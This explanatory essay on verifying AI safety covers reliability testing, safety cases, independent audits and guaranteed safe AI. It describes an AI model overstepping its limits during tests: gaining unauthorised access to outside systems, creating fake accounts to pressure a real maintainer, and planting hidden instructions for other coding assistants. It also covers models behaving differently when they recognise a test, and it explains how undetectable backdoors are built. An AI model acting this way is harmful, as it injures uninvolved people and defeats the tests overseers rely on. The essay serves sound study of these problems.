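Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

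(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The pump's manufacturer had 10,000 simulated days without a dangerous low. One wearer's day counts as one trial because the 288 doses within a day are not independent. The bound is 3/10,000, or 0.0003 dangerous lows per wearer per day. If a million people wear the pump, that allows about 300 dangerous lows every day. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one a day across a million wearers, the manufacturer would need three million simulated days without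 a dangerous low.

If one of the 10,000 days had ended in a dangerous low, the bound would be about 4.7/*n*. The engineers would then want to retrain the network, and they would have to restart the count because the clean days were evidence about the old weights. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

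### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target in their paper comes from civil aviation, which requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that barely met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may carry many such systems.

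By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion another way. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and then watches the system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The observer should believe that it will survive another *t* hours with probability

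*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without a failure. Someone who starts out very confident in the system can reach the same conclusion with less testing, but that conclusion then comes mostly from their initial confidence.

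Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, published a similar argument that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could expect to wait 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

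Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because each further gain in reliability takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total running time in testing grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

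There is an exception for systems that receive few inputs but that a computer can test quickly. Butler and Finelli worked out the expected test time for their flight example if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs the system receives | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |

The pump receives twelve inputs an hour. If each dose were an independent trial, then by the same formula, testing would take about 380 years on one computer, or less than five months on a thousand, which a manufacturer could afford.

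Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt remains about the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the test oracle, which judges its outputs. For the pump, the harness is a set of simulated patients. If none of them ever catches flu, 380 years of computing will not show how the pump performs for wearers who do. Some later authors had assumed that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, but the two denied this. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

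Aviation's certification standard at the time, DO-178B, required good engineering practice rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method, including testing, could show with enough confidence that a product met such a limit. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which led them to add separate safety mechanisms, like the pump's limiter.

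Redundancy is a limited way around these numbers, because multiplying the failure rates of separate components, as in ARC's example of the three conditions, assumes that they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers might use several models this way to detect malicious inputs. But Littlewood and Strigini had explained that the independence assumption usually fails because some inputs are hard for everyone. When researchers had separate teams write the same program, combining the versions was more reliable than using one, but much less reliable than independence would imply. Language models trained on largely the same text probably share many blind spots too.

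Littlewood and Strigini were just as critical of proofs. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The bug hunts in CompCert and the verified distributed systems have since provided some of that evidence, which favours proofs as long as the specification and the tools are right.

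### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test. They also point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The car would then have changed its own environment, and the test would have been run under conditions that no longer exist.

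Evaluations of language models are often much shorter than the tasks people later give the models. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company was most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, and a day was too short to test those properly.

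Testers can also be wrong about their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

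### Inputs an adversary chooses

Suppose the pump's network proposes an overdose for one pattern of glucose readings in a billion. The 10,000 simulated days contain 2.88 million doses, so if patterns came up at random, the test would have about a 0.3% chance of including that pattern. Few wearers would ever encounter it by accident. But an attacker who knew the pattern and could tamper with the sensor's signal could produce it at will. The failure rate on random inputs therefore doesn't limit how often this attacker could make the network propose an overdose.

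*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can produce a network with a hidden flaw that no practical amount of testing will find. The method uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check.

1. The trainer starts with an honest network and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, hidden in details too small to notice.
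2. If there is a valid signature, the network gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the honest network's output.
3. A tester without the key who found an input on which the two networks differ would have found a valid signature, and so would have forged one.
4. If nobody can feasibly forge signatures, nobody can feasibly find such an input.

Someone who examined the weights might notice the added part. The paper therefore gives a second construction, for one training method, in which even a person with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the two networks apart. This relies on the further assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

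The theorem rules out any general method of certifying an untrusted supplier's network from its answers alone. Because it assumes a malicious trainer, it doesn't show that honest training ever produces the kind of flaw it describes. Such a flaw also would not help an attacker get past the limiter, whose proof holds for any network.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was running capture-the-flag exercises to measure the hacking skills of new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To see the models' full ability, the institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

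Mythos 5 tried to get into the simulated network through a real, unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches its target through software that the target uses. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute could not tell at first when the model had understood that its actions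 were real.

In October, UK AISI published a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, the software around a model regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran Mythos 5 from each version 25 times.

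Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions to the summary. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, as long as the summary contained more than about four of the additions. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would therefore have formed a much better opinion of it. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

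The second part of the study tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model started a capture-the-flag exercise with a summary of failed attempts, as in July. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
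|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

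The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to carry out the attack, so it might attack if the task were easier. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, but its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the repeats added no new information, the bound would be 3%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

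The researchers chose circumstances that had already provoked an attack, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in ordinary use. Their approach is a sensible way to find behaviour too rare to appear in a random sample. To turn 60% into a rate for customers, they would have to know how often a customer's task puts Mythos 5 in a similar position.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group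 of people scored 0.92.

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning more often mentioned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations the model does not take to be tests.

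UK AISI ran into the same problem in 2026. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less and showed much more awareness on both measures, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

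More tests of the same kind would not establish how often a model fails in real use if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it always recognises a test and behaves well, but misbehaves on one real task in a hundred. It could pass a million tests and then fail 10,000 times in its next million real tasks. From the test results, the rule of three would have bounded its failure rate at three in a million.

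Awareness of being tested can also raise the attack rate, because a model that believes nobody real is involved may attack more readily than it would in real use. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The 32% in the table may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real person.

Yet a model's belief that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is. Mythos 5 often justified its attack on the real maintainer by writing that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for this claim when asked. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Another was that the date was 2026. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. OpenAI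 also found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

The researchers could measure all this only because they had the models' full written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect what drives a model. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it there.

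### Can tests alone be enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing cannot guarantee safety, at least for very capable systems. Testers can miss failures, and an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs. Every empirical guarantee also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use. This makes it hard to rule out a system that detects features found only in tests and behaves differently when it does, and it weakens guarantees over long periods. Later evidence of evaluation awareness, in which models recognize that they are being tested, supports this part of their argument.

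Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept that adversarial testing, varied simulations and a better theory of how networks generalise could all strengthen the evidence from tests. But they expect developers of more capable systems to need their approach, which derives its guarantees from a mathematical model of the world. They draw an analogy with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

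One reply is that a test runs the system people will use, while a proof is about a description of it. For instance, eight verifiers failed to detect the backdoor in Szász and colleagues' digit reader, but running it on ordinary images with 32-bit arithmetic would have shown it failing almost every time.

Tests can also expose failures that nobody thought to specify. The exercise in July was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also revealed a willingness to deceive and attack an uninvolved person. A specification for Mythos 5 would probably not have included a rule about fake accounts on a software project. But a much simpler requirement, that no data may leave the test network, would have prevented the incident without anyone having to foresee it. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise insist that evaluators must build test environments a model cannot break out of, however well aligned it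 seems.

Tests can show that a model of the world is false, and this is the defense of testing most relevant to guaranteed safe AI. Bridge engineers trust their theory partly because they have measured how much load steel and concrete can bear. Suppose the engineers of an insulin pump prove that a dose is safe using equations for the wearer's metabolism, and the equations predict a glucose level of 90 an hour later. If an accurate blood test then shows 55, the equations are wrong for this wearer, and no proof that assumed them could have revealed the error.

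Dalrymple and colleagues could accept all three replies, since none of them shows that tests are enough without proofs. It is still disputed whether a guarantee based on a model of the world needs weaker assumptions than one based on tests. For the pump, the assumptions are similar. The tester assumes that simulated patients resemble real ones, and the prover assumes that the metabolic equations describe real patients. The simulator probably runs on the same equations, in which case an error in them would undermine both guarantees.

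## Safety cases: assurance as a reviewed argument

The pump's manufacturer has a proof about the limiter and a test result about the network, but neither shows that the pump is safe to wear. Before a regulator approves the pump, the manufacturer has to explain how the proof and the test result fit together and what evidence covers the risks they leave out. Engineers call this explanation a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

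The claim is the statement that a reviewer should accept. The evidence may include proofs, test results and expert opinions, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The context is the setting in which the claim applies, such as which patients will wear the pump and with which sensor. A good safety case also records reasons the claim might be false and what the engineers did about each one. Engineers usually arrange all this as a tree, splitting the main claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support directly.

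### From nuclear sites to AI

Britain made safety cases a legal duty in one industry after another, often after a disaster. The government began to license nuclear sites following a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and operators had to justify the safety of their sites in writing. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988, led to a similar duty for offshore platforms. Railway operators had to submit safety cases from 1994, and the Ministry of Defence came to require them for military aircraft.

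A company that has to submit a safety case argues that its system is safe, and the regulator decides whether to believe the argument. In other industries, a regulator writes detailed rules and an inspector checks that companies follow them. Safety cases suit AI because nobody yet knows which rules would make an advanced model safe. However, they also let the company seeking approval make the first judgment about what counts as a danger.

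### A safety case for the pump

Suppose the manufacturer's main claim is that the pump is acceptably unlikely to cause an overdose that leaves the wearer unconscious or dead. The context is adults with type 1 diabetes who use the approved sensor. The argument addresses two ways the network could fail. It may fail in conditions the simulator covers, which the tests suggest is rare. If it fails in conditions nobody simulated, the limiter caps the dose and the wearer can treat the low blood sugar by eating sugar.

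| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limiter never passes more than four units in an hour | Code proof | The clock, processor and motor work | A battery change might erase the record of recent doses |
| In simulated conditions, the network causes a dangerous low on at most 3 days in 10,000 | 10,000 simulated days without one | Simulated patients resemble real ones | None of the simulated patients catches flu |
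| An adult can recover from four unwanted units by eating sugar | Judgement of diabetes specialists | The wearer notices in time | The wearer may be asleep |

The clinical judgement is the weakest part of the argument. The specialists considered only a single hour at the cap, but if the sensor reads too high all night, the limiter can pass up to 32 units in eight hours. The pump's alarm for falling glucose doesn't resolve this doubt, though the engineers might think it does. It relies on the same sensor as the network, so it would stay silent all night.

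A very strong proof cannot make up for weaker support for the other sub-claims. Suppose a reviewer is 99.9% confident in the first sub-claim, 95% in the second and 80% in the third, and the main claim needs all three. The probability that all three are true is at most 80%, and could be as low as 74.9% because the doubts of 0.1%, 5% and 20% may add up. Removing the remaining doubt about the proof would raise the lower figure by only 0.1 percentage points, so adding a second, independent sensor would probably help the wearer far more.

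### Assurance 2.0

The most demanding recent standard for such arguments comes from Robin Bloomfield, a dependability researcher, and John Rushby, a verification researcher. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they wrote that safety cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well but were "floundering" with autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

They want the argument to be mainly deductive, so that if every sub-claim is true, the claim above them must be true as well. The pump's case fails this test because all three sub-claims in the table could be true and a wearer could still die after a night at the cap. To repair the argument, the engineers would have to add a fourth sub-claim, that the pump never stays near its cap for more than an hour without somebody noticing, and they have no evidence for it. A reviewer will spot this gap more easily as a sub-claim without evidence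 than as a missing step in a paragraph of prose.

Uncertainty remains at the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports the smallest claims. Bloomfield and Rushby measure how strongly a piece of evidence confirms such a claim. One way is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose specialists approve a suitable cap 95% of the time but also approve an unsuitable one 60% of the time. Their approval is weak evidence, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely for a suitable cap. A clinical trial would be stronger evidence if suitable caps passed it 95% of the time and unsuitable ones 5% of the time, a ratio of 19. Someone has to estimate these percentages before the ratio can be calculated.

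Bloomfield and Rushby also ask engineers to search systematically for defeaters, their word for reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. A report of an adult who passed out after four units would rebut the specialists' judgement, because it is evidence that they were wrong. Learning that the simulator and the network's training data came from the same equations would undercut the test result, because the network might still be safe but the 10,000 clean days would be weaker evidence of it.

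Reviewers should accept the main claim when it is "indefeasible", which means that no credible doubt remains that would change their decision. They can accept a few minor doubts as residual risks if the safety case states them openly. This standard applies to the argument and doesn't set how much risk is too much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a company's monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, and finds a defeater. To work through the method, it assumes that the remaining doubt is minor because it concerns how quickly the company detects an attack, not whether it can. That assumption would be wrong for an attack that does most of its damage in the first few hours.

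Heidy Khlaaf trained in formal verification and assessed safety-critical software before turning to AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argued that AI developers make a more basic mistake by confusing safety with alignment. A safety engineer asks whether a system could harm people in a particular setting, and a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still harm people. Khlaaf wanted developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, as makers of self-driving cars do, before assessing its risks. Defining those conditions is easy for the pump, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model does not know what its customers will do with it.

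### Safety cases for AI models

Alignment researchers have mostly dealt with this by arguing only about catastrophes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make.

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but measures such as monitoring would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it despite those measures, but it will not.
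- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

They expected developers to move down the list as models become more capable. Inability is the easiest to test, so the UK AI Security Institute began there. Its 2024 template for an inability argument about hacking starts with ways a model could help cause serious damage, such as finding weaknesses in critical software. The developer chooses tasks to represent each one, tests the model on them and argues from the failures that the model lacks the skill.

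Under Assurance 2.0, that last step needs its own sub-claim that any model able to carry out the real attack would also succeed at the tasks. Nobody can prove this. The argument also becomes outdated quickly. A developer could hardly use it now for Mythos 5, which attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project during a test. Later papers therefore sketched safety cases based on control and on debate, whose theorems hold only if training works as assumed.

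The two communities differ most over how much assurance is enough. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. Engineers can often estimate whether they have met such a figure because they have decades of records on pumps and valves. There are no records of AI catastrophes, so an AI company's safety case has to rest largely on judgements such as "unlikely", which Bloomfield and Rushby would accept only after someone had tried hard to defeat them.

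### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She argued that they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe. A team that sets out to justify the pump will point to its 10,000 clean days. The same team would probably find the sensor that the network and the alarm share much sooner if it tried to work out how the pump could kill someone.

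The best-known example is a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (*The Nimrod Review*, 2009). Most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

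Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can supply the hostility that the authors lack. But independence helps little if the reviewer lacks the time or the will to examine the evidence. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

Explicit defeaters answer Leveson better because they make the search for faults part of the job. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), users of Assurance 2.0 counter confirmation bias by writing counterclaims and whole counter-cases against their own argument. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggested that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case" from someone arguing the opposite. But writing doubts down is not enough. BAE left about 40% of the Nimrod's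 listed hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was finished.

Other researchers have tried to quantify confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a "Baconian probability", which counts how many of the identified defeaters the engineers have resolved. If the pump's engineers had listed nine and resolved seven, the score would be 7|9. It would be the same whether the remaining two were both typing errors in the manual or one was the shared sensor. An engineer could also raise the score by listing ten easy doubts and resolving them all. Such scores help a reviewer see what remains, but they can't replace a judgement about how much each doubt matters. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves deny that a single measurement can capture confidence.

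### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has come closer than most companies to publishing safety cases for its models and letting outsiders criticise them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released METR's review alongside the report.

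In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its new report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 as of 15 July, 13 days before UK AISI noticed signs of Mythos 5's attack.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the conclusion with eight claims:

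1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that the company already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
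5. The company's safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some contexts.
6. They would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one from undetected misalignment that affects everything.
7. The company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic is only mildly confident that its safeguards would stop a model that was misaligned throughout, so a lot depends on the third claim, that no such model exists. The company argues that such misalignment is unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and also given its alignment assessment of the current ones. It judges that experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". These four reasons can add up to a strong case if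 they are independent. But Anthropic also judged its earlier models partly by testing them, so if a model can recognise a test and behave well, at least two of the reasons may fail together. Anthropic lists this ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations.

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers called their assessment "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and did not investigate the company's systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

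METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, METR accepted something close to an inability argument but was not convinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

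Capabilities are the fastest-changing part of this argument. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, the safety case will weaken with each release unless the evidence about safeguards and alignment improves.

METR had previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting its reasons. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR found too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone,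 but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An engineer using Assurance 2.0 would reject a safety case in that condition even if the system turned out to be safe, because the same faulty reasoning may support a false conclusion in the next one. In the nuclear industry, an operator cannot run a plant without an accepted safety case. No such rule applies to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's current safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

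A safety case can also go out of date if the company stops doing what the case describes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A reviewer who reads only the company's argument cannot find such a gap until the company reports it.

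### The outside audits companies have promised

Access has since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

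METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could state its conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

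Some critics think METR is too close to the company for that. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably exclude auditors with ties like these. METR's reviews so far have not been deferential, but Anthropic chose METR, and a less critical reviewer could replace it.

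Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate the important questions as scientists would and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the evaluators' work. The November redactions show how much this approach depends on the companies' consent.

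In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the internal standards.

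## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

The pump's safety case combined a proof about the limiter with a test result and a clinical judgement, and the judgement was the weakest part. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for replacing as much of this kind of judgement as possible with calculation. Its proponents want to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, state which outcomes are acceptable, and then prove, or at least calculate, how likely an AI system is to produce only those outcomes.

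### Machines that run only proved code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research made the boldest version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and with people who might use it to do harm. Training a model to behave well offers little protection against such people, because anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain it.

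Tegmark and Omohundro started from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so the computer's owner does not have to trust whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build this check into hardware, so that a graphics processor would be physically unable to run code without a valid proof. A "provable contract" would require the same kind of check before a physical action. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not start until a secure chip had confirmed that the order met the rules.

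Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software, the processors running it, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and the group would have to get past every check.

AI systems would write the programs and the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it, and no AI would write the proof checker. This division of labour relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof means searching through candidates whose number grows exponentially with the proof's length. If a proof of length 2*n* splits into two independent halves, the search shrinks from about 2²ⁿ candidates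 to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding such splits, much as programmers already divide programs into functions.

They also expected that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. They argued that little would be lost, because networks are better than other programs at learning but have no special advantage once the learning is done. The pump's manufacturer would ship a verified dosing program extracted from the network instead of the network itself, though nobody can yet extract programs this way from large networks.

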